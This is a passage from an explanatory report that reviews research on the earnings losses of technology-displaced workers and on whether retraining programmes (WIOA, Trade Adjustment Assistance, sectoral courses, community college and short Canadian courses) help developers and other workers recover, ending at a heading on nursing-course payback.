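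*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Mei and Rindels, who used the National Longitudinal Surveys, in which the government follows the same people for decades. Their sample had more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost jobs in steadier ones and with people who never lost a job.

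The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, describes the disrupted jobs as shrinking in number and involving a lot of routine work. This description fits clerks and machine operators better than software developers, whose numbers grew for most of the period. "Technology-displaced" in this study therefore means that technology reduced demand for the person's occupation, regardless of the employer's industry.

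People from the disrupted occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Their real earnings in the new job were more than 3% lower than before, while the others lost almost nothing. Over ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. On these figures, if someone earning $100,000 would have reached $120,000 in ten years without losing her job, she would reach about $110,000 if technology had displaced her and about $115,000 if she had lost her job for another reason.

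The immediate loss of 3% is much smaller than the long-term loss of 25% that Jacobson and colleagues found in Pennsylvania, but the 3% covers only people who had found work, and the 25% measures what workers with long service lost through displacement. Mei and Rindels also had to decide whether each occupation had shrunk because of technology, imports or changing tastes, and these causes often overlap.

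Mei and Rindels attributed the losses mainly to "occupational downgrading", in which people move to more routine jobs that require less analysis and skill with people. They thought this happened because the technology that eliminated the old jobs had also made the workers' skills less valuable.

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skill requirements in online job advertisements to estimate how much technology had changed each occupation, then looked at what happened to people who lost jobs in it. An occupation can keep hiring while its new jobs require skills that a laid-off worker never needed. A bookkeeper who kept accounts on paper, for example, may find that every vacancy requires accounting software. She then moves to a lower-paid occupation where she can still use what she knows. Braxton and Taska estimated that technological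 change accounted for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

This process would affect developers if employers began to expect skill with AI agents and laid-off developers lacked it. It implies that some people leave an occupation because its entry requirements have changed, even though jobs remain. A short course could help them return, and would take much less work than learning a new field. But Braxton and Taska mostly studied occupations in which employers wanted more computer skills, and technology workers already have many of these. The study is also of little help in judging what would happen if employers needed fewer developers.

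Some of the Goldman results are encouraging for technology workers. Younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative losses about half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers. According to the note, they changed occupation more readily and moved into more analytical work. Many developers have a degree and live in a large city, but those with 20 years' experience don't have the advantage of youth. Developers also do highly analytical work already, so they may have less room to move up in this way.

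People who took vocational or technical training within three years of losing their jobs also saw their wages grow by about two percentage points more over the next decade, and they were 10 points less likely to return to unemployment. The difference is not necessarily due to the training, because people who enrol may be more motivated or have more savings.

Technology-displaced workers fell further behind other displaced workers if they lost their jobs in a recession. The gap in time unemployed grew by about three weeks, and the gap in the risk of leaving the workforce grew by five percentage points. Technology-displaced workers who lost their jobs between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

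### Broad skills and later moves

Averages hide differences between people in the same occupation. One developer may know only programming, while another also understands hospital billing. In *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) tested whether such differences predict later moves. They took a random sample of about 2.4 million Americans who had listed at least five skills on LinkedIn before 2022, measured those skills between 2020 and 2022, and followed their careers from 2023 to 2025.

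The researchers first arranged 16,753 skills in a network, using a method similar to the one Hosseinioun and colleagues applied to occupations. Statistics, for example, may count as more basic than machine learning. A person scores high on specialisation if most of their skills are advanced ones that few other skills build on.

They also sorted the skills into 12 domains, such as software and data, finance, law, and health care. A person's diversity score is roughly the number of domains her skills cover, adjusted for how evenly she spreads them:

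Diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of a worker's skills in each domain. A developer with 20 skills scores 1 if all are in software, 1.65 if 16 are in software and 4 in health care, and 2 if 10 are in each.

Very specialised people tend to have less diverse skills, so the researchers also compared each person with others who were about equally specialised. They divided the person's diversity score by the highest score attainable in that group, which they call the diversity frontier. If the frontier for the second developer's group were 5, her relative score would be 1.65 ÷ 5, or 0.33.

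People with more diverse skills were slightly more likely to make a lateral move (a change of role at a similar level of seniority), and slightly more likely to make one into an occupation with lower AI exposure. Each probability was about 0.1 percentage points higher for every one-standard-deviation increase in skill diversity. Moving closer to the frontier was associated with an increase of 0.8 points in both, apparently for a change from the bottom of the scale to the top. Specialisation was not clearly associated with moves to less exposed occupations.

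These effects are very small. The researchers had complete data on 1.6 million people, and in a sample that large even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Carpanelli and colleagues nonetheless describe the results as strong support for their theory. They also write that people near the frontier were especially likely to take up AI skills, but this is true only in the simple averages. After they adjusted for age, industry, number of listed skills and other differences, those people were slightly less likely to do so.

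The direction of the result still suggests that a developer who learns something about health care while employed may find it a little easier to move. It does not show that the knowledge causes the move, because curious or restless people may both learn more widely and change roles more often. People also report their own skills, and some include things they hardly know.

The study covers workers of all kinds, most of whom had not lost a job, and it counts role changes within a company as well as moves between companies. Workers with broader skills also tended to be in lower-paid occupations. A developer who moves to a less exposed job may have more security but earn much less.

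## Whether technology workers misjudge other fields

Pessimists claim that technology workers underestimate the demands of work they have never done. The skills that people list on LinkedIn do not test this claim, because they show what people think they know rather than how they judge unfamiliar work.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that someone misjudged what would happen. A developer who takes a 30% pay cut to become a teacher, for example, may have expected the cut and wanted the job anyway.

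### Surveys of developers

No study appears to have compared what technology workers expected of a new field with what happened when they moved. *Exit the Code* (Massoni, Duarte and Oliveira, 2025) comes closest. It surveyed 221 working developers in Brazil in late 2022 about whether they intended to leave the profession. Developers who saw more career alternatives were less committed to software, and less committed developers were more inclined to leave. But the researchers did not ask what the alternatives would require, or follow the developers to see how they fared. They surveyed current developers partly because former ones are hard to recruit, which may be why so little is known about former developers.

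The same team had earlier interviewed 25 people who had left software work. Their most frequent complaints about the work were poor task planning (39 mentions) and poor requirements (33). They mentioned the threat of obsolete skills 16 times. Someone could leave software for these reasons without believing that another field is easy.

Commercial surveys mostly ask about job searches. In Stack Overflow's *Hopping instead of hustling* (2023), 79% of more than 1,000 developers were at least considering a new job. In the 2026 survey by Dice, a careers site for technology workers, 74% of respondents planned to change employers. Neither figure shows what these people think they would need to know to work in a hospital or a bank. Some developers do have experience to judge by, since 22% of those in JetBrains' *Developers' Lifestyles* had worked in another field before moving into IT.

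Yoder (2026) reports in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* that information on people who retrain because of AI is also scant. The head of Teachers of Tomorrow, an American teacher-training programme, told Yoder that applications had risen 30% in a year and that many entrants thought teaching was less vulnerable to AI than their old jobs. People can believe that teaching is more secure and still expect it to be difficult.

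Few of the laid-off technology workers in the Canadian records or LinkedIn's figures went into health care, which may suggest that most did not think the field was easy to enter. However, the figures do not identify people who tried to enter and failed.

### Claims to knowledge

People sometimes claim knowledge they cannot have, which psychologists call overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people do this more when they rate their own expertise highly. In one experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had invented, including "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed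 more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another experiment, the pattern persisted even when the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms were made up.

A further experiment tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. The researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz rated their geography knowledge higher, and were then more likely to say they knew of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. An introductory course that begins with easy material might have a similar effect on someone considering a new career, but the experiment did not involve career decisions.

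These results support the pessimists less than they seem to. People overclaimed about the subjects they thought they knew, so a developer should be more likely to overclaim about software than about nursing. To support the pessimists, an experiment would have to show that expertise in one field makes people overrate their knowledge of another. The results do apply, however, to fields that technology workers believe they understand. For example, a developer who has maintained a hospital's billing system may know many medical terms and assume that she knows how a ward works.

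### Forecasts of finding work

The evidence is better on whether unemployed people overestimate their chances of finding a job. *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2021) uses a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which included 948 unemployed people between December 2012 and June 2019. Respondents gave the percentage chance that they would have a job within three months, and the paper compares their answers with what they reported in later interviews.

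The forecasts helped predict who would find work. In their 2020 draft, Mueller and colleagues reported that 18% of people whose forecasts were in the lowest tenth found a job within three months, compared with 72% of those in the highest tenth. But the average forecast was 8 percentage points too high, about a fifth above the true rate. This implies an average forecast of about 48%, when roughly 40% found work.

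People who had just become unemployed forecast their chances of finding a job about right on average, and the excess optimism was mostly among the long-term unemployed. People with longer spells of unemployment found jobs at much lower rates, but their forecasts were lower by only about half as much. When the researchers followed the same people from month to month, their forecasts did not fall at all. In a second survey, of people claiming unemployment benefits in New Jersey in 2009 and 2010, forecasts rose by about two percentage points for each extra month without work.

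A newly laid-off developer may therefore have a fair idea of her chances of finding a job, but may not lower her expectations enough if the search takes a long time. She could turn down a reasonable job at an insurer because she still expects a software company to hire her. Such mistakes seem likely to do only modest harm. In the researchers' model of job search, correcting everyone's beliefs would reduce the share of workers unemployed for more than six months by 2 to 3 percentage points.

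The survey covered unemployed people in general, fewer than a quarter of whom had a college degree. Respondents estimated their chance of finding any job, which someone can judge accurately without knowing how long it takes to learn accounting, for example.

### Beliefs about pay elsewhere

Workers also misjudge what other employers would pay them. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) added questions to a German household survey in 2019. They asked employed people whether they would earn more, less or the same if they had to leave their job and find another in the same occupation within three months. For respondents who agreed, they linked the answers to administrative pay records and compared each person's answer with the pay changes of former colleagues who had left the same firm, drawn unemployment benefit and found work elsewhere.

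Workers assumed that other employers paid about the same as their own. Where leavers' pay rose by 10 percentage points more than at other firms, employees expected leaving to raise their pay by only about 1 point more. The main estimate rests on 206 people, but a different benchmark, which predicted pay changes from the records of many other people who had lost their jobs, gave a similar result. The pattern varied little with education.

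People at low-paying firms were too pessimistic about their pay elsewhere, and some underestimated it by about 10 percentage points. People at high-paying firms were fairly accurate when the researchers compared them with former colleagues, but too optimistic against the second benchmark. Many technology companies pay well, so their staff may be too optimistic as well. A developer might think her salary is the going rate for her skills when part of it comes from working for a high-paying employer.

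This is relevant to moves between sectors because the question kept the occupation the same. A developer could misjudge what a hospital pays but still know how much she would have to learn there. The study does not show what she would expect if she became a nurse.

In a separate online experiment, Jäger and colleagues told randomly chosen workers what similar people earned. These workers revised what they expected to earn elsewhere, as well as their plans to look for a job or ask for a raise. Jäger and colleagues also cite work by Belot, Kircher and Muller, in which unemployed people searched more widely after learning about alternative occupations. Those job seekers had apparently been overlooking suitable work, the opposite of the mistake pessimists attribute to technology workers.

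### The Nokia test

Barrios-Fernández and colleagues considered whether mistaken expectations could explain why Nokia's former staff did worse than people displaced by other Finnish firms. Nokia's prestige might have made its staff too optimistic about their prospects, or high salaries and severance pay might have raised the lowest pay they would accept. Either could have led them to turn down reasonable offers. The researchers had no data on expectations or refused offers, so they argued from the workers' circumstances.

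The researchers concluded that the extra unemployment among Nokia's former staff was unlikely to be voluntary. Severance pay and start-up grants raised their taxable income by 17% relative to the comparison workers immediately after they left, so they could afford to wait longer than most for a new job. But they were 39 years old on average, with 1.5 children, and most had not earned enough to stop working. The extra unemployment was mainly among people without degrees, who could least afford to refuse a job, and it was still there after three years.

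They also argued that if people had been wealthy enough to live without a job, their total income would not have fallen so far. This is less convincing, because total income here means wages, investment income and benefits, so someone living on savings would also have a low income. The timing is stronger evidence, because few people could have lived for three years on even the largest severance payment.

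High wage demands also do not explain the graduates' results well. If graduates had held out for better offers, they should have been unemployed longer than comparable graduates from other firms or ended up with better pay, but the records show neither.

Barrios-Fernández and colleagues accepted that over-optimism could explain some of the early difference, but reasoned that people whose incomes had dropped so sharply would soon have changed their plans. Mueller and colleagues' findings cast doubt on this, since the job seekers they followed did not become less optimistic as their searches went on. The two studies do not directly conflict, however, because a large fall in income may be a clearer warning than another month without an offer.

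The test also compares Nokia's staff with other workers who had lost their jobs, so it would not detect excessive optimism that both groups shared. It gives some reason to doubt that Nokia's staff were unusually unrealistic about jobs and pay. But the researchers were studying optimism about finding work, so the test cannot show whether Nokia's staff underestimated how much they would have to learn in another field, which is what the pessimists claim.

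Optimism might have mattered more for those who started businesses. Their firms outside Nokia's own fields closed at a high rate, as one would expect if the founders had misjudged unfamiliar industries. But the founders might equally have known the risks and accepted them because Nokia was paying part of the cost.

### Two rival explanations

A move can fail even if the worker judged the new field correctly. She may not be able to afford the training, or employers may undervalue people from outside the field. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

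| | Workers underestimate the field | Workers cannot afford the training | Employers undervalue outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations before training | Too low for time, cost or difficulty | About right | About right for the work itself |
| Who trains | Many people, some of whom drop out when it proves harder than expected | Mainly people with savings or a partner's income | People who can do the work but then get few offers |
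| Effect of accurate information | Fewer enrol, and fewer of them drop out | Little change | Little change in job offers |
| Effect of paying for the training | More enrol, but many still drop out | More enrol and finish | More finish, but few get jobs |
| Performance once hired | Worse than the workers expected | Similar to others with the same training | Better than insiders hired at the same pay |

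If lack of money is the main obstacle, few technology workers are likely to start long retraining, because those who cannot afford it will know that in advance. Few went into health care, which is consistent with this. A developer who enrols and runs out of money halfway through has either had bad luck or underestimated the cost.

The Nokia evidence counts somewhat against this explanation. If money had been the main obstacle, severance pay and the Bridge programme's training should have helped former Nokia staff recover better than the comparison workers, but the former Nokia staff did worse. However, university tuition is free for Finnish citizens, so money is probably a bigger obstacle in the United States.

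There is less evidence about employers, and it concerns applicants who have been unemployed for a long time. In audit studies, researchers send employers invented applications that differ in one respect and count the replies. Mueller and colleagues note that some of these studies found far fewer replies for applicants who had been unemployed longer, while others did not. They estimate that about 85% of the fall in job-finding rates as unemployment lengthens comes from differences between people, because those with the best prospects find work first. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that employers' reluctance to hire the long-term unemployed is not the main cause of the fall. None of this evidence shows how employers treat a software-company developer who applies to a hospital.

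An audit study could test whether hospitals prefer insiders by sending them pairs of applications for programming jobs, identical except that one applicant had worked at a software company and the other at a hospital. A lower reply rate for the outsider would show such a preference, but it might be justified, since the insider already knows what a medication order contains. To find out whether hospitals undervalue outsiders, researchers would also have to compare the work of the people hospitals hire. If hospitals set a higher bar for outsiders than the job requires, the few they hire should outperform insiders on the same pay. The American firms that grew more productive after hiring skilled technology workers in the early 2000s may have hired people whom other employers undervalued, but successful firms may also have attracted better recruits.

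Training providers could test the other two explanations more cheaply. They could ask applicants from technology jobs to predict how long the course would take them, what it would cost and what they would earn afterwards, then compare the predictions with the results. Giving accurate figures to a random half of the applicants would show whether misjudgement affects who enrols and who finishes. Offering grants at random would show how many people had judged the course correctly but could not pay for it.

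## What evaluations of retraining have found

To measure how a nursing course affected a developer's earnings, evaluators have to estimate what the developer would have earned without it. They base the estimate on other people's earnings, which is difficult because people who train differ from people who don't. Those who train may be more determined, for example, or have worse prospects.

### How evaluators estimate the effect of training

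A before-and-after comparison shows how much trainees' pay changed, but not whether the training changed it. People often enrol soon after their pay has fallen, and many would have recovered some of it without training. Economists call the drop in pay before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s. Suppose a group of trainees earned $40,000 each until they lost their jobs, $25,000 in the year they enrolled and $38,000 two years later. Comparing the last two figures makes it seem that training raised their pay by $13,000, although they still earn $2,000 less than before they lost their jobs.

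A matched comparison works like the estimates of displacement loss, but it pairs each trainee with a similar person who did not train. If the matches' pay rose from $25,000 to $34,000 over the same two years, the estimated effect of training is $4,000. This method removes any recovery in pay that the two groups share. It can't account for differences that the records omit, such as determination or a partner's salary.

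In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which applicants get a place, so winners and losers should be equally motivated on average. Evaluators usually compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners who never attended, because those who stay away may differ from those who attend. A good trial shows how the offer of a place affected applicants, but it can't show whether the course would help people who would never have applied, or whether trainees took jobs that others would otherwise have had.

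### Public training under WIOA

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) funds most public job training in the United States. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who trained under the act from 2012 to 2024 with a matched group who received only help with their job search. For workers from occupations with high AI exposure, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. The researchers attributed the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to growth in courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

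The version Hyman and colleagues published in August 2025 had a different emphasis. It covered 108,215 periods of training up to 2023 and reported averages for all those years combined. Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter, roughly 25% less than trainees from other occupations. Those aiming for an AI-intensive job gained $1,039, 29% less than $1,470. The researchers concluded that exposed workers did better by avoiding AI-intensive work than by moving further into it.

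The 29% figure, which attracted attention as a penalty for choosing AI-related work, is a rough comparison. The $1,470 is the average for all trainees from exposed occupations, including some who were aiming for AI-intensive jobs. People who chose those jobs may also have differed from the other trainees in ways that the matching missed. They still earned more than people who had not trained.

In later versions, Hyman and colleagues added data for 2024 and focused on how the gains had changed over time. Their estimate of the rise changed little as they revised the paper, with an intermediate version putting it at $900 to $2,900. They revised their account of workers from less exposed occupations more. In August 2025 they wrote that recent years accounted for most of the gains in every group, but in the latest version they describe high returns for less exposed workers throughout. Both versions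 imply that exposed workers usually did best by leaving exposed work.

The recent gains may be due in large part to the job market. In the August version, the researchers noted that the best results came when employers were short of staff, and suggested that a certificate is worth more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. Hiring has slowed since then, so someone who finishes a course in late 2026 may gain less than $3,000 a quarter.

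The August study also measured earnings for only three quarters after people left the programme and had occupation codes for just 22% of training periods. Its main sample included only people with earnings in every quarter, although adding the others barely changed the estimated gains.

### A less favourable study of the same programme

Jacobs and Canedy (2026) were more pessimistic in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, which analyzed 23 million WIOA records for 2017 to 2023. They found that 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry, and that few moved to work that was harder to automate. Pay often rose, but they thought much of the increase might be ordinary recovery from the Ashenfelter dip.

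Only about 5% of these participants received formal training, while the others mainly got services such as job matching and career advice. Among those who trained, 76% earned more afterwards. About 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual tasks, compared with about 22% of other participants. Trainees were therefore more likely than participants overall to move to less routine work, though most still didn't.

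The two studies also differ in whom they compare and in what they mean by automation.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Trainees | Everyone who received substantial help under the act |
| Main comparison | Similar people who had only job-search help | The same people before they entered the programme |
| Measure of automation | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks that earlier computers and machines could do |

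The two measures can rate the same move differently, as when a customer-service representative becomes a truck driver. This kind of move was common, and driving heavy trucks was the largest single occupation among trainees after WIOA courses. Hyman and colleagues would count it as a move away from AI, because a language model can draft a reply to a customer but can't drive a truck. On a scale of routine work, it might bring little improvement, since driving involves a lot of repetitive manual activity. Jacobs and Canedy chose the routine-work scale, the older of the two, because AI had barely affected employment before 2023.

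The matched comparison by Hyman and colleagues is the better guide to whether training raised pay. Trainees in Jacobs and Canedy's records had earned only about half as much as other participants before they entered the programme, so they had more room to recover. In the matched comparison, trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the programme, even though they had not been matched on pay. The gains are therefore less likely to have been only recovery, but the trainees may still have been more determined than their matches.

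Jacobs and Canedy's measure of automation is also limited because they could calculate their full index of pay and tasks for only about 1% of the records. The rest lacked usable information on pay or occupation. They also left out people who had no earnings after the programme, which probably makes the results look better than they were.

### Randomised trials of training for IT and other sectors

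*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials of programmes that train people for sectors where local employers want staff. Two of the providers trained people for IT. Per Scholas, in New York, taught courses of about 15 weeks. Year Up gave people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes in IT or business and finance, followed by a six-month internship, often at a large company.

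| Programme | Work it prepared people for | Earnings gain in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, entrants around 2004 | Computer repair and technical support | 35% |
| Per Scholas, entrants around 2012 | IT | 26% |
| Year Up | Mainly IT, business and finance | 39% |
| WorkAdvance, four providers including Per Scholas | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport and environmental clean-up | 14% |

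The gains lasted. Year Up's was still 34% in the fifth year. *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, an entry on the evidence-review site Social Programs That Work, reports an increase of 30%, or $8,251, in the seventh year of what appears to be the same trial. But sector-specific courses don't always raise earnings. One WorkAdvance provider, St Nicks Alliance, trained people for environmental clean-up and had little effect on what they earned.

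The programmes raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid work. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the sector they had trained for. At Per Scholas, 54% of applicants who won a place gained a relevant credential, compared with 8% of those who did not. Katz and colleagues thought that recognised certificates helped outsiders get past employers' usual requirements, and that support from the programmes also mattered. Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed many people in jobs quickly, then shifted towards training. The change in their results suggested that the teaching itself contributed.

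These results are encouraging for people who want to enter IT from low-paid work, but they are less informative about people leaving IT. A displaced developer already knows more about computers than a 15-week course would teach her. The general approach might still help her if a hospital helped design a short course in clinical data and then hired people who completed it. None of the trials tested such a course for experienced technologists.

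Providers also screened applicants with interviews, reading and mathematics tests and, in some cases, drug tests. This screening could not have biased the comparison because it took place before the lottery. But the results apply to people who pass the screening, and a programme that admitted everyone might do worse.

### Long courses for displaced workers

Most of the sector-specific courses lasted less than a year, but many of the occupations recommended to technologists require longer study. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2002) examined about 97,000 people in Washington State who lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s. About 16,000 of them later earned credits at a community college, a public institution that offers mainly two-year courses. A year of credits raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men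 and 13% for women.

Workers' earnings depended more on what they studied than on how long they studied. A year of mathematics, science, health or technical courses raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women. About a third of this gain came from higher hourly wages and the rest from more hours of work. Other courses, including business and sales, had little or no effect.

Students earned less than expected for the first two or three quarters after leaving college, so an evaluation that stopped then would have missed the benefit. The researchers also found that earning even one credit seemed to raise men's pay by nearly 7%. A single credit was unlikely to cause such a large increase, so they concluded that the people who enrolled were already likely to earn more. They therefore based their estimates on the gain from each additional credit. This reduces the bias, but people who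 complete more credits may also differ from those who complete fewer.

The losses from displacement are much larger than the gain from one year of college. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan argued in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* that governments would need to make comparably large investments in skills to offset these losses fully. For example, if a man earned $100,000 before losing his job and $75,000 afterwards, a 14% gain from a year of technical courses would raise his pay to $85,500, recovering less than half of what he had lost.

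In a larger study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), Benjamin Hyman found that training can raise displaced workers' earnings, but that the gain may not last. He studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that offers training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lose jobs because of imports. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, and cases were assigned to them nearly at random, so he could compare similar workers who had and hadn't received help. Among the 300,000 workers in his data, approval raised total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, but the annual gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

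Hyman concluded that training, rather than the extra unemployment benefit, produced the lasting part of the gain. In the most disrupted areas, the programme also made people more likely to change industry and move to places with better job markets. Part of the gain may therefore have come from moving, and a laid-off developer who retrains but stays in a town with few vacancies might gain less.

Earlier evaluations were much less favourable. The US Department of Labor commissioned a large one, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012). The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which called for Congress to end the programme, cited that evaluation and three before it as evidence that participants' employment had not improved. None of these evaluations used random assignment. If participants came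 from places with worse prospects than the workers they were matched with, the comparison would make the programme look less effective than it was. Hyman's method avoids this problem, but it measures the effect only for borderline cases, which one investigator would approve and another reject.

Better records would help settle such disagreements. Will Raderman notes in the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* that a few states have begun to add job titles and hours to their wage records.

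### Degrees that build on earlier work

The largest gains appear in *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025), a study of Danish workers who could no longer do their old jobs after an injury. Only some Danish vocational qualifications give direct access to a university degree. A carpenter can enrol on a degree in construction architecture, while a blacksmith with comparable skills would first need years of secondary school. The researchers compared workers with and without direct access, before and after they were injured. Those who completed a degree moved from disability benefits to full-time work and earned 25% more than before the injury.

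The degrees took three to four years, and people chose ones that built on what they already knew. Humlum remarked that no craft workers had taken up programming, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Rebuilding careers* (2025). These choices support the idea that existing domain knowledge makes retraining easier. A carpenter who designs buildings still uses what he learned on building sites. A developer who studies health informatics, the management of medical data, would keep more of her knowledge than one who studies nursing.

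But the carpenters differed from developers in two ways. They had lost their physical strength but kept their knowledge of construction, while a developer whose work AI has taken over may find that employers no longer want her knowledge of code. The carpenters' usual alternative to a degree was also living on disability benefits, so they stood to gain more from one than a healthy developer, who can normally find some kind of job.

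Few of the injured workers went back to education. The share was about 30% among those in their 20s and 30s, 7% among those in their 40s and almost zero among those over 50. The researchers estimated that about a third of middle-aged workers could have profited from a degree but did not pursue one. University is almost free in Denmark and injured workers receive an income while they study, so fees and lost pay would probably deter even more people in the United States.

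In Canada, too, few workers who lose their jobs return to study, even among those who already have a postsecondary qualification. In *Fine tuning or re-skilling?*, Handler found that close to 10% of workers with such a qualification who lost jobs from 2009 to 2013 returned to college or university within three years. Almost 60% of those who returned changed field. Men were less likely than women to switch to a health subject.

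### Short courses after a layoff

Few people will spend three years on a degree, so shorter courses are an obvious alternative. In *Does taking short postsecondary programs or independent credits benefit recently displaced workers?* (2022), Frenette and Handler followed 39,935 Canadians who lost their jobs from 2010 to 2014. They compared those who completed a college certificate or diploma, which normally takes one or two years, with those who didn't study, adjusting for earlier pay, education, industry and other differences.

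People who gained a certificate or diploma had substantially faster earnings growth, especially in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and health care. Short courses in other subjects brought no relative gain, and people who enrolled but did not finish did about as well as those who never enrolled. Graduates of short technical or health courses earned an average of $36,100 in the year before they were laid off and $47,700 five years after, according to Immigration News Canada's *Know how workers in Canada benefit from short postsecondary courses*.

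Microcredentials, which require only a few courses, had much worse results. People who completed one after a layoff lost substantial earnings relative to those who did not study. The course may not have caused the loss, because people who most urgently need a job may choose the shortest course. But the study does not support the idea that a few weeks of classes will usually restore a displaced worker's pay. These courses predate current AI tools, so a short course in using AI agents could have a different effect.

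The published averages for all graduates of short courses also give a rough idea of how long the investment takes to pay off. Five years after the layoff, graduates earned $6,530 more than in the year before it, while people who hadn't enrolled earned $2,447 more. Graduates' annual earnings had therefore risen by about $4,100 more, but they had earned much less while they were studying.

| Period after the layoff | Graduates' change in earnings, relative to people who did not enrol |
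|---|---|
| Year of the layoff and the next two years | −$27,600 in total |
| Third to fifth years | +$12,800 in total |
| Balance after the fifth year | −$14,800 |

If the advantage stayed at about $4,100, graduates would break even almost nine years after the layoff, not counting fees. This calculation uses the raw averages, without Frenette and Handler's adjustments. Some graduates may also have earned less because they could not find work, so studying may have cost them less than the table implies. Graduates of technical and health courses would break even sooner because their pay rose more.

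### The aerospace programmes of the 1970s

Trainees in most of these studies had earned far less than a developer, so the unemployed engineers of the early 1970s are a closer comparison. American aerospace firms laid off tens of thousands of engineers, scientists and technicians after cuts to defence and space spending and the cancellation of a supersonic airliner. *Programs To Aid Unemployed Aerospace Professionals* (Thompson, 1975) treated the attempts to help them as a test of whether public and private schemes could support people forced to change career in mid-life.

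In April 1971 the federal government started a $42 million programme that paid for job searches, moving costs and retraining. A typical participant was 35 to 54 years old, with 11 to 20 years of highly specialised experience. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians* and found it reasonably successful but short of its goals. The Department of Labor reported that the programme had helped about 30,000 of the 50,000 people registered find work, but the auditors considered the 30,000 figure too high. Only 10,365 people received financial help, about 35% of the target.

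The most successful parts prepared people for particular jobs. The government paid researchers to identify industries and public services that could use aerospace skills, such as water-pollution control and fire protection. One of these studies led to courses that enrolled 329 people, of whom 302 had jobs by January 1973, mostly related to their training. In a separate pilot, city governments in 34 places recruited displaced professionals for middle-management posts. Of 371 participants, 297 found work, although a federal employment scheme subsidised some of the jobs.

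Placement rates of 92% and 80% are high for experienced engineers in a weak job market, but neither scheme had a comparison group. The organisers may have chosen people whom employers already wanted, and the economy was recovering by early 1973. A private employment agency told GAO that it placed only 10% to 20% of such engineers, but about half of those registered with it refused to move, and the retrained engineers may have been more flexible.

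Most professionals who found work took a pay cut. In early figures, the cut averaged about $2,500 a year, or 17% to 25% of a typical aerospace salary. Many delayed their search because they hoped to get their old jobs back, and resisted lower-paid work in related fields, which is some evidence that they were too optimistic about being rehired.

Employers had doubts too. Some suspected the engineers would return to aerospace at the first opportunity, and some were reluctant to hire older people. Time magazine reported that companies had placed advertisements saying aerospace experience was not acceptable. Engineers had a reputation for ignoring costs because the government had paid for the best of everything. A course could teach an engineer about water treatment but might do little to change how employers viewed his aerospace background.

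### Low-paid trainees and well-paid technologists

The typical WIOA trainee is much less like a displaced developer than these engineers are. Trainees in the study by Hyman and colleagues had earned about $40,000 a year, and many had been cashiers, clerks or customer-service staff. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warned against applying the results to everyone. A gain of $3,000 a quarter would raise annual earnings from $40,000 to $52,000, still less than half the median technology salary.

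Highly paid workers have less to gain from a new qualification and give up more income while they study for it. Jacobs and Canedy found that a participant's previous occupation and industry were the best predictors of improvement, probably in part because people from low-paid jobs had more room to move up. Year Up raised earnings by 30%, or $8,251, in the seventh year, which implies that the control group earned about $27,500. The same course is unlikely to add 30% to a salary of $120,000.

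Technologists' education may help them learn faster than the average trainee. Half of the Washington workers who studied had been to college before, so their results may apply to technologists somewhat better than the trial results do. The Nokia evidence helps little here because the test of the Bridge programme did not separate the effect of training from the effects of the programme's other options.

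Hyman and colleagues found that people from computing occupations were unusually good candidates for retraining for more AI-intensive work. They ranked 23 occupational groups by how well workers who took this route did, in both pay and AI content. Only computing, legal work, and a group that covers arts, design and media had positive scores. But a computing worker who retrained this way would still be in a job that AI might affect heavily. The computing group also includes support technicians, and those who used a programme for mostly low-paid workers may have little in common with senior developers.

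### The payback on a nursing course

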